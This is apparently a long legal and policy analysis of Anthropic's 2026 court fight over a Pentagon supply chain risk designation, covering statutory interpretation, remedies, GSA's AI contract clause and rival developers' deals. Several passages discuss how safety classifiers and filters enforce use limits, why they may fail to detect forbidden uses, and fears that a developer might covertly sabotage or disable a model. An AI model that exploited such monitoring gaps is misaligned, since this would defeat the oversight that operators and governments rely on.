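Judge Henderson thought Congress had meant something much narrower by "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she reasoned that it should cover the same sort of intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. People often read lists this way. They would understand that a museum rule not to "smash, scratch or otherwise alter" the statues doesn't forbid a conservator from cleaning them, although cleaning a statue does alter it.

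The word "maliciously" provides another textual argument for her reading. If "manipulate" covered every change that limits a product, whatever the motive, the statute would apply even to a supplier that innocently introduced an unwanted function, and Congress would have had no reason to mention malice.

The majority has textual arguments too. "Extract data" is in the same list and has no motive attached to it. Congress could also have copied the older statute's wording in 2018, but it wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Courts usually assume that Congress changes words for a reason. Still, the change to "any person" settles only who can create the risk. Congress may have wanted to cover a criminal gang or a resentful engineer, who might tamper with military software without being an adversary in the usual sense. That does not mean Congress also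 wanted to cover a company that tells its customer what its product should not be used for.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the statute's own words suggest Congress had different threats in mind. A dictionary is of limited help because "manipulate" can describe something innocent, like moving a lever, or something wrongful, like rigging an election. Only the rest of the sentence can show which kind Congress meant, and most of it is about hostile acts. Henderson has the stronger argument, though the majority's reading is not absurd.

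She also worried that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice, writing: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Any large customer can threaten to end a contract if a supplier doesn't agree to its terms. The designation adds an official finding that the company endangers the country and an order that stops the Pentagon's contractors from using its product in their military work. A developer willing to give up a Pentagon contract might not be willing to risk those consequences.

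Henderson concluded that Congress did not intend the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case has her arguing that Anthropic *did* fall within the definition. The summary has evidently lost a "not".)

### A hearing after the decision

Anthropic first saw the Pentagon's supporting materials on 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed the designation. Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. Anthropic argued that he had no good reason to skip the advance notice that Section 4713 requires.

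The majority answered that any error was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" before the Secretary, so it could no longer show that the lack of an earlier hearing had hurt it.

Hegseth's rejection of Anthropic's challenge, which made the error harmless, came after the lawyers had argued the case. The judges heard oral argument on 19 May and two days later ordered both sides to file further briefs. Hegseth rejected the challenge on 3 June, the day before those briefs were due. The court later combined Anthropic's second petition with the first and took another round of briefs, which Henderson would not have ordered.

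The late hearing had some value, because by June Hegseth had received Anthropic's account of how its models work. But he was reviewing his own decision, which he had publicly called final and which his lawyers were defending in two courts. Officials are easier to persuade before they have committed to a decision, which is a good reason for Congress to have required notice beforehand.

On the constitutional claim, the majority held that the need to move quickly let the Pentagon act before hearing from Anthropic. Judge Lin had found no such need. The Pentagon's own schedule makes the urgency hard to believe, as Anthropic pointed out in its emergency motion in March, because the department was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding its own contractors to use it. The government could fairly say that troops who depend on a model need time to replace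 it, which explains the six months but not why Anthropic couldn't have had a week to reply.

A different panel of the same court had recently been stricter in *Hesai*, where the sensor maker did not have to show that a response would have changed the Pentagon's decision. On 19 August, Anthropic sent the judges in its own case a letter about a new authority, presumably to point them to *Hesai*. The two decisions are compatible because Anthropic eventually got a chance to answer the evidence and Hesai did not. But together they suggest that an agency that skips the notice could defend its decision by holding the hearing during the lawsuit, reaching the same decision, and then telling the court that the mistake made no difference.

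### How the statute affected the speech claim

The majority's broad reading of Section 4713 also made Anthropic's First Amendment claim harder to win. The court found that the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". Because Katsas had decided that a developer's restrictions could be a risk under the statute, the government had a lawful reason that fitted the facts. Judge Lin had decided that a refusal could not be a risk under Section 3252, so the official explanation made no legal sense, which made it easier to suspect that officials were hiding their real reason.

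The majority also described the protected speech more narrowly than Judge Lin did. It contrasted Anthropic's refusal with the company's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology", which was easy to rule out as the cause of the designation because years of such support had caused no trouble with the Pentagon. But Judge Lin was mainly concerned with Anthropic's public criticism of the department's own demands, and the majority's contrast does not explain why Michael complained about that criticism in his memo.

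### Where the courts really disagree

Under the majority's reading of Section 4713, Judge Lin could not have rejected the designation on the ground that Anthropic was open about its limits. The statute also explains some of the difference over evidence. The Pentagon needs some sign of hostility or deceit to show that a supplier might secretly sabotage a weapon, but it needs only a developer's own description of its model to show that the developer trains it to refuse things. Both courts could therefore be reasonable, even though the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record "slim" and the appeals court in Washington found it "ample."

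But the courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. Judge Lin would not infer bad intentions from an Anthropic executive's question about the military operation, while the majority counted the Pentagon's uncertainty against Anthropic. Each approach suits a different purpose. A commander choosing equipment should avoid a product he has doubts about, even if the doubts later prove unfounded. But an official about to declare a company a national security risk should first try to resolve his doubts, which in this case he could have done by asking.

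The judges also disagreed about trust. Swingle told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic had taken an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations. The San Francisco court rejected this kind of argument because the government could not connect a difficult negotiation to any likely act of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit did not require that connection. The statute explains only part of this difference, because Section 4713 still requires a risk to the product, and two companies can argue bitterly over a contract without either one tampering with anything.

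Judge Lin and the majority had a more practical disagreement about updates. In response to concerns about them, Judge Lin said the Pentagon could keep the old version or buy from a competitor. The majority rightly thought that keeping the old version was no solution, but that doesn't rule out her other option, since the Pentagon can buy a competitor's model without designating anyone. The case for a designation is strongest when someone other than the Pentagon buys the model. A main contractor might build Claude into a system that the Pentagon then depends on, and tracking down every such use could take a long time. Judge Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with this, while the majority was willing to let Hegseth use a designation to avoid that work.

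The underlying question is how far judges should defer to officials on national security. Judge Lin cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist organizations. The challengers wanted to teach such groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The justices accepted the government's prediction that even this help could support violence, and they allowed officials to rely on informed judgment where hard proof is unavailable. They also wrote that national security concerns do not permit judges to give up their role.

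Both courts could find support in *Holder*. In that case, the government had also predicted how an organization would behave, and it won. But findings by Congress and a sworn statement from the State Department supported that prediction, while the one about Anthropic rested on four pages by the official who had been negotiating with the company. Judge Lin was willing to defer to an expert judgment, but she wanted to see the reasons for it.

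The majority was more willing to leave the matter to the Pentagon. It held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job and that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, had questioned at the May argument whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth. In April the same three D.C. Circuit judges had refused to suspend the designation, partly because the country was at war.

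Judges have good reason to be modest about whether a particular model is reliable enough for combat, but not about what "manipulate" means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves and not to accept an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous. Katsas and Henderson's disagreement over the definition is therefore an ordinary one about language, and other judges could side with Henderson without questioning any military judgment.

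### Where the cases stand in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court ("en banc"). A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for an en banc rehearing, and appeals courts grant very few.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the case raises "questions of exceptional importance". Anthropic argued that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even when nothing suggests hostility or a bad motive. It also complained again about the missing notice, and said that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, earlier D.C. Circuit decisions and the August ruling.

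The conflict with the August ruling is the weakest of these points, because Judge Lin was applying a different definition and the majority did not dispute her reading of it. The argument that the case is important is much stronger, because no other appeals court may hear cases under Section 4713. With most federal statutes, if one appeals court misreads the law, another can disagree, and the Supreme Court may step in to settle the disagreement. Here, if the majority was wrong about "manipulate", the mistake will last until the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress corrects it.

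Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take Anthropic's case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Before the September decision, outside groups had filed fifteen briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, though judges don't decide cases by the number of briefs on each side. A group of trade associations filed one of the fifteen. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which was part of that group, has since called the decision "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

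The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it. A rehearing would vacate the September judgment but leave the designation in force unless the judges suspended it or ruled against it. If the court refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear it. WIRED, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, expected that appeals over the two designations could last for years.

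It is unclear whether the government appealed the August ruling in San Francisco in time. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the day after the ruling that the government was expected to appeal. Federal rules gave it 60 days, which would put the deadline in late October.

The paused Ninth Circuit appeal against the March injunction, listed in Anthropic's brief as No. 26-2011, is separate. The D.C. Circuit ruling that both sides were waiting for has now come, but Judge Lin had already replaced the temporary injunction with a permanent one, which leaves little to decide in the older appeal. To undo the August ruling, the government must appeal that ruling itself.

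In such an appeal, the government would cite the September decision's reasoning on notice and motive, though the Ninth Circuit would be free to disagree with it. The decision would be far less useful for defending the Section 3252 designation, because Anthropic could point out that even the two judges who ruled against it did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of that statute.

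## What can the government still do to a developer that keeps its limits?

The government can stop buying from a developer that keeps its usage limits, and it can refuse to sign any contract that contains them. In the August ruling, Judge Lin blocked the government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and the Section 3252 designation, but she did not restrict the government's ordinary powers as a customer. The government also has powers that don't depend on being a customer, such as those under the Defense Production Act and export controls. She didn't rule on those because the case didn't raise them.

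### What Judge Lin ordered

Judge Lin explained her decision in the ruling and put her commands to the government in a separate order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes. She declared that the government had violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions. She set aside the designation, the boycott and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's ban, so none of them has legal effect. She also permanently barred the government from enforcing its directives against Anthropic.

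Judge Lin also sent the designation back to the Pentagon, which could therefore consider Anthropic again under Section 3252. It cannot revive the old decision, so it would need to make a new one with new reasons.

The government argued that an injunction was unnecessary if the judge was setting its decisions aside. It relied on *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which the Supreme Court suggested that judges should not add an injunction when a milder remedy is enough. Judge Lin replied that setting the decisions aside would not deal with Trump's post or stop agencies from following it again. Trump was not a defendant, so her order restrains the agencies that would have to carry out his instructions.

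Government lawyers also said Anthropic was doing well, noting that it was still speaking freely, its valuation had risen and no agency had yet terminated its federal contracts. Judge Lin attributed this to her March injunction and did not trust the government to hold back without one. In March, the government's lawyers had refused to agree to an order against the boycott, saying the Pentagon would "take action as needed".

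In March the judge had delayed her injunction for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency suspension. In August she refused the same delay. The government had obeyed the earlier injunction for five months and had not identified any harm from it.

The outcome for each agency depended on what it had done after Trump's post.

| Agencies | Free speech and due process claims | Claim that the agency imposed an unauthorized sanction |
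|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Anthropic won | Anthropic won |
| Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, GSA, the personnel office, the housing finance regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Anthropic won | Anthropic won |
| Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA | Anthropic won | Government won |
| Social Security Administration, Federal Reserve Board, National Endowment for the Arts, Executive Office of the President | Government won | Government won |

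Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against the four bodies in the last row, and it had not sued every agency. The Departments of Justice and Agriculture, for example, were not defendants, although Trump's post was addressed to them too. An injunction normally binds only the parties and those working with them, so it may not cover these departments. If one of them enforced the ban now, Anthropic could bring the same claims and cite the favorable ruling.

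The injunction also does not cover what the housing finance regulator does as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies it runs in that role. The court left this out because Anthropic did not respond to the government's argument that a court may not interfere with the regulator's work as conservator.

### Why the separation of powers claim failed

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power to order a government-wide ban. This kind of argument succeeded in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it.

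Anthropic's passing references to four procurement statutes were not enough to support its case. It had not brought a claim under any of them, and the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds his powers under a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Anthropic's brief mention of Congress's control of spending was not enough either.

The judge left open whether a president may exclude a company from all federal work whenever he likes. She decided only that Anthropic had not proved he can't. Another developer could sue directly under the procurement statutes, or explain in more detail why the Constitution gives a president no such power.

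### Ending the relationship lawfully

The order accompanying Judge Lin's March opinion allowed the government to take "any lawful action that would have been available" to it on 27 February (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). Judge Lin left the same freedom in place in August.

The Pentagon was already moving to other suppliers before the August ruling. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. MeriTalk also reports a 29 September deadline for removing Anthropic's software from military and contractor networks, which it attributes to Trump's directive. But Judge Lin had blocked that directive in March, so the deadline needed another legal basis, probably the Section 4713 designation, which was still in force.

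The government could still use the ordinary methods in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its main rulebook for purchasing, against a developer without such a designation. The easiest method is to let the contract expire. Many federal contracts run for a year and give the agency an option to extend them. The agency can decline to extend without finding fault with the supplier or giving it a hearing.

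An agency that doesn't want to wait can usually terminate the contract "for convenience", meaning that its needs have changed. It must pay for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit the supplier expected on the rest. A supplier can challenge the decision as an abuse of discretion or an act of bad faith, but rarely wins. Terminating a contract for cause is harder because the supplier must have failed to do what it promised, and enforcing a limit the government agreed to is not such a failure.

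These methods end particular contracts. To keep a company out of new contracts across the executive branch, the government must suspend or debar it.

Debarment usually lasts no more than three years. The official in charge must prove a serious cause, such as fraud or a willful failure to perform a contract, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). The company receives notice of the reasons and can respond before the final decision. Suspension is temporary and applies during an investigation or court case. It requires adequate evidence and an immediate need to protect the government, and the company can contest it only after it begins. Officials may use either measure to protect the government but not to punish the company.

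A developer probably could not be debarred just for declining a contract term. Debarment usually depends on whether the government can trust the company to deal honestly and do the work, and a company that states its limits before signing has been honest about them. Judge Lin described Anthropic as "permanently debarred" by the government-wide ban, though the government had not used the debarment procedure.

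The procedure does not fully protect a supplier that is waiting for a decision. The $45,000 limit on subcontracts that Judge Lin cited applies to companies "proposed for debarment" as well as those already debarred, so a developer could lose business even if it later wins its case.

The First Amendment still applies to all of these methods. In *Umbehr*, a trash hauler lost his contract with a Kansas county after criticizing its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that he could sue, even though the county could have ended the contract for no reason. But when an agency gives no reason, a developer has little evidence of retaliation. Anthropic's case was unusually easy to prove because the President and the Secretary of War announced their reasons to millions of people.

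In explaining why Hegseth's boycott had legal consequences, Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce it by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. She has now forbidden this, but a contractor that loses a bid might never find out that its use of Claude was the reason.

### Making the demand a standard contract term

The Pentagon can also avoid a dispute with any particular developer by asking every developer for the same term. Hegseth's January memorandum requires the "any lawful use" term in all contracts for AI services. The memorandum is an instruction to Pentagon officials, so a developer is bound by the term only if a contracting officer puts it into a proposed contract and the developer signs.

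For a developer that wants to keep its limits, the result is much the same as exclusion, except that the Pentagon would not need to accuse it of anything and retaliation would be hard to prove. If the term also covers contractors and subcontractors, as the Pentagon wanted in Anthropic's case, the developer could not expect to keep its limits by selling through another company.

A contract condition can still violate the First Amendment if it reaches beyond what the government is paying for. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had required groups that received federal funds for fighting HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded program. An "any lawful use" term is more likely to survive a challenge if it covers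 only the model the Pentagon is buying. A demand that the developer drop the same limits for its private customers, or stop defending those limits in public, would be much more vulnerable.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies throughout the government can use. This year it proposed a term much like the Pentagon's, then backed away from it.

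GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of its AI clause, required contracting officers to include the clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The key provision, which the law firm Baker Botts quotes, gave the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause also took precedence over conflicting commercial terms, so a developer's ban on surveillance would not have bound an agency that wanted to use the model for lawful surveillance.

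The draft would have affected developers that had never dealt with GSA. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the underlying model's developer complied with the whole clause, even though it had bought access to the model on standard online terms it could not negotiate.

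Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft came out after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the dispute led to the draft. The clause is dated February, and another law firm, Alston & Bird, dates the first version to January, before the ban. GSA may simply have been following the same policy as the Pentagon.

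Contractors objected, and GSA published a very different draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA replaced the broad license with one limited to each contract's purposes and scope of work. The government could use only the model's commercially available features. This was a large concession to developers, because an agency that bought a model to process benefit claims could not later use it for surveillance merely because the law allowed it.

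GSA released the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation" from its regulations. A class deviation works as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it sooner and could add it to existing contracts. The public will be able to comment again when GSA begins the formal rulemaking.

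Will's account of the changes does not mention a return to the "any lawful Government purpose" license, so GSA has probably not adopted the Pentagon's term for civilian agencies. But under the final clause, GSA's requirements still override a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. A developer would be wise to write its limits into the scope of work that the agency signs, because a policy on its website might have little effect if it conflicts with the contract.

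The final clause also addresses some of the Pentagon's worries about Claude. A developer must report certain material changes to its model within seven calendar days, including changes that weaken its safety guardrails or worsen its performance. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". It may also suspend its use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems that the contractor had not yet fixed.

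Hegseth was supposed to consider milder measures like these before designating Anthropic, though they would not satisfy him completely. As Will describes the reporting duty, it covers weaker guardrails but not stronger ones, so a developer that trained its model to refuse more requests would have to report the change only if it counted as worse performance. A dishonest developer might not report it at all. But an agency with the right to test a model and stop using it at any time has a good deal of protection without calling the developer an adversary.

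The power to suspend use also makes a civilian agency less likely to end a dispute like Anthropic's by declaring a supply chain risk, because the agency can just switch the model off. That hurts the developer's revenue, but the agency isn't telling the developer's other customers that the company is dangerous. GSA's clause can make a contractor pay some of the costs of removing a system after a termination for cause, but it caps them at 25 percent of the affected order.

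### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have had the opposite effect from the designation by requiring Anthropic to keep supplying the military. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew its main powers periodically. Those powers let the president require a company to accept defense orders it can fill and to put them ahead of its other business. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. A company that willfully disobeys can face criminal penalties.

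It is uncertain whether these powers could force a developer to supply a model without usage limits. The government's best argument is that Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, so the Pentagon would be ordering a product Anthropic had already supplied, and Anthropic would not have to write new code.

But under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may turn down a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could point out that the two limits had applied to the Pentagon since the start of their relationship. The government would probably reply that the phrase covers things like price and credit, and that Anthropic's terms were not regular because it had one usage policy for the public and a looser one for the military. Both readings are plausible. The government could also try to avoid the problem by using the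 allocation power, which lets the president set conditions.

An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing requests would be harder to defend. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic does not sell a Claude that never refuses. Such an order would also raise the compelled speech objection.

Judge Lin did not need to resolve any of this, but she counted the threat as evidence that officials saw Anthropic as essential rather than dangerous. That inference is a little too simple, because a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, which is one reason governments worry about supply chains.

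The government's particular fear, however, was that Anthropic would secretly tamper with a future model. Forcing the company to keep supplying models would increase that danger, because Anthropic would have a new grievance and the Pentagon would still be running its software. Hegseth was apparently prepared to take this risk to get rid of the limits, so his threat is strong evidence that he did not really fear sabotage.

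Trump made a vaguer threat in the post that announced the ban. He warned that if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences". He did not name a law that would let him do this.

### Export controls and Congress

The government can also restrict a developer's sales to people outside the government. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict what companies may provide to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, treats the government's new control over model releases as a licensing system in practice.

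Judge Lin did not connect the June order with the dispute over usage limits, and Anthropic did not challenge the order in that case. The government acted against the same company, but that alone does not show that it acted for the same reason.

The August ruling would also be of limited help against an export order. Much of the ruling depends on the wording of Section 3252 and on the Administrative Procedure Act. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual judicial review. A developer could still argue that officials had used export controls to punish its speech or had denied it due process. But it would need its own evidence, and a court would probably be reluctant to second-guess a decision about which foreigners may use a powerful model.

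Congress could settle several of these questions more directly than the courts can. It could amend Section 4713 to require malice or deception, which would reverse the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, or it could specify that a supplier's openly stated terms are never a supply chain risk. It could instead require every federal supplier to permit all lawful uses.

A law restricting the uses themselves would probably matter more. An "any lawful use" term permits only what the law allows, so each new legal restriction narrows it. If Congress stopped agencies from buying Americans' location records without a warrant, the Pentagon could not use Claude or any other model to analyze records bought in violation of that law, whatever its contracts permitted and whether or not the developer had asked for a limit.

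## How have other AI developers and contractors responded?

On 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off, its rival OpenAI reached an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI accepted a version of the "all lawful uses" term but still announced limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google and Elon Musk's xAI also accepted versions of the term, according to press reports. These deals all preceded the August ruling, so they show how developers responded to Anthropic's punishment, but not whether its court victory made any of them more willing to limit government use.

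Contractors that build products with Claude have had a more urgent problem. Since March, they have had to find where they use Claude in their military work and replace it there. After the September appeals decision, some lawyers suggested they consider dropping Claude altogether.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI published part of its contract on 28 February and an amendment on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines", two of them nearly the same as Anthropic's. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", and the restrictions that follow are mostly narrower than the red lines.

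| OpenAI's stated limit | What the contract forbids |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data (added on 2 March) |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring | Taking over decisions for which the same laws and policies require human approval |

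OpenAI's weapons clause forbids only what existing rules already forbid. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires thorough testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. If the Pentagon approved such a weapon under the directive, the clause would not keep OpenAI's model out of it, whereas Anthropic's limit would have kept Claude out.

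OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the device itself, while the agreement covers only models that run in the cloud. This argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but less convincing for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could receive its targets from a model in a data center.

The surveillance clause in OpenAI's agreement changed within days. The original version required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes, and it barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It did not address Amodei's main objection, which concerned records the government can lawfully buy. Under the amended version, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon agreed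 that this covers commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

The amendment's words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for information about Americans that the Pentagon collects incidentally. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so government lawyers could argue that it only restates the law. OpenAI reported that officials already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. But buying data without a warrant is generally legal, so on an ordinary reading of the clause, the Pentagon accepted a limit stricter than the law. OpenAI announced the amendment on the same day that Emil Michael wrote, in his memo on Anthropic, that insisting on terms stricter than the law made a company a supply chain risk.

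OpenAI also said that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. The published text supports this most clearly for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date, which lawyers would usually read as including later changes. Other parts of the contract may settle whether later changes apply.

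### Can the safety layer enforce the limits?

OpenAI relies on technical controls and its own staff as well as the contract. It keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the training and filters that make a model refuse some requests. It runs the models itself and can update classifiers, which are smaller programs that look for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and its safety researchers are also involved. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract, though it wrote that it did not expect this.

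OpenAI claimed that these arrangements gave it more protection than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. The claim has some merit on technical enforcement, because OpenAI might notice a violation, while Anthropic had only its contract to rely on.

In the internal message that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards mostly "safety theater". He argued that a model usually lacks the information to determine whether a human will review its output before a weapon fires, whether the records it is analyzing belong to Americans, or how the government got them. A classifier that receives only the text going in and out has the same limitation. Amodei apologized for the message's tone on 5 March. He had written it within hours of Trump's post, before OpenAI amended the deal.

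The amendment answers part of his criticism because it explicitly covers purchased data, but it doesn't help a classifier recognize that data. OpenAI's engineers might do better than its software because they can ask what a project is for, but only if they are working on the right project. The company wrote that it was "confident" its models could not power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The published evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, although the combination of a contract, cloud deployment and human staff is probably harder to get around than a contract alone.

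OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in early March that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI developer the same terms and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

OpenAI's control over its own safety layer is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael said he feared that Anthropic might change or disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic had no means of doing so. OpenAI operates its models for the Pentagon, updates the filters and can make the models refuse more tasks. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of Section 4713, a developer creates a risk by training a model to refuse tasks, whatever its motives. OpenAI seems to fit that description at least as well as Anthropic does.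 The main difference between the two companies is that OpenAI agreed to the term the Pentagon wanted.

The government may have reduced that control since February. In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A new filter that blocks a forbidden use could count as a modification, and suddenly ending the contract could count as disabling the model. The effect on OpenAI depends on how the Pentagon writes the memo into its contracts.

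Anthropic could cite the OpenAI deal as evidence of retaliation, because the Pentagon gave a friendlier company a surveillance limit much like the one it had punished Anthropic for keeping. The deal is much weaker evidence on weapons, where OpenAI accepted existing law and policy as the limit and Anthropic did not.

### Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Google, xAI and OpenAI each won a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million in 2025, as Anthropic did. The three companies took different approaches to limiting government use of their models.

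xAI conceded the most. Axios reported in February, a few days before Anthropic's deadline, that the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful uses. On that standard the law is the only limit, and in practice the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually be the ones who decide what the law allows.

In 2025, Google dropped from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. That December, it supplied the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. In late April 2026, press reports described a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. According to those reports, the two sides agreed that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google accepted that it had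 no right to veto lawful operations and agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

If the reports are accurate, Google's agreement mentions the same two dangers as Anthropic's policy but gives Google little power to address them. Its "should not" is also weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment. Google's promise to adjust the filters is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's position, since OpenAI said it was unwilling to remove key safeguards for national security work.

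Microsoft and Amazon are relevant mostly as cloud companies that host other developers' models as well as their own. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with both, along with Google, OpenAI and SpaceX (which had acquired xAI in February), to put AI on classified networks for lawful operational use. It is unclear from the announcement whether Microsoft or Amazon negotiated any limits.

Both companies had reason to want Anthropic to win, because they sell Claude to their customers. After the designations in March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon said that customers could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary order in San Francisco. It warned about the disruption to contractors and agreed with Anthropic that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or let machines start a war by themselves.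 Microsoft's later agreement with the Pentagon does not prove that it changed its position, since a company can hold that view and still sell cloud services to the military.

Different rules would apply to a similar dispute in Europe. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so a company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract. The French developer Mistral has been building models for defense.

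### The employees' brief

Some of the clearest support for Anthropic came from employees of its competitors. On 9 March, the day Anthropic sued, 38 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief that they signed in their personal capacities. Judge Lin cited the brief on the chilling of speech.

They argued that if the Pentagon no longer liked Anthropic's terms, it could have canceled the contract and bought from another developer. They also defended the limits, saying that today's models are not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human oversight, and that developers' contractual and technical limits are an important protection until Congress passes laws on these uses.

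The brief is good evidence that Anthropic's concerns were common among the people who build these systems. It doesn't show what OpenAI or Google thought as companies, and both later signed agreements with the Pentagon. But employees have some influence over their employers, because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. A developer that gives up its limits may therefore lose researchers, even if the Pentagon rewards it.

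### How the designation disrupted contractors

In April, four trade associations told the D.C. Circuit how the Section 4713 designation was affecting their members. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) describes terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and explains why removing Claude is difficult.

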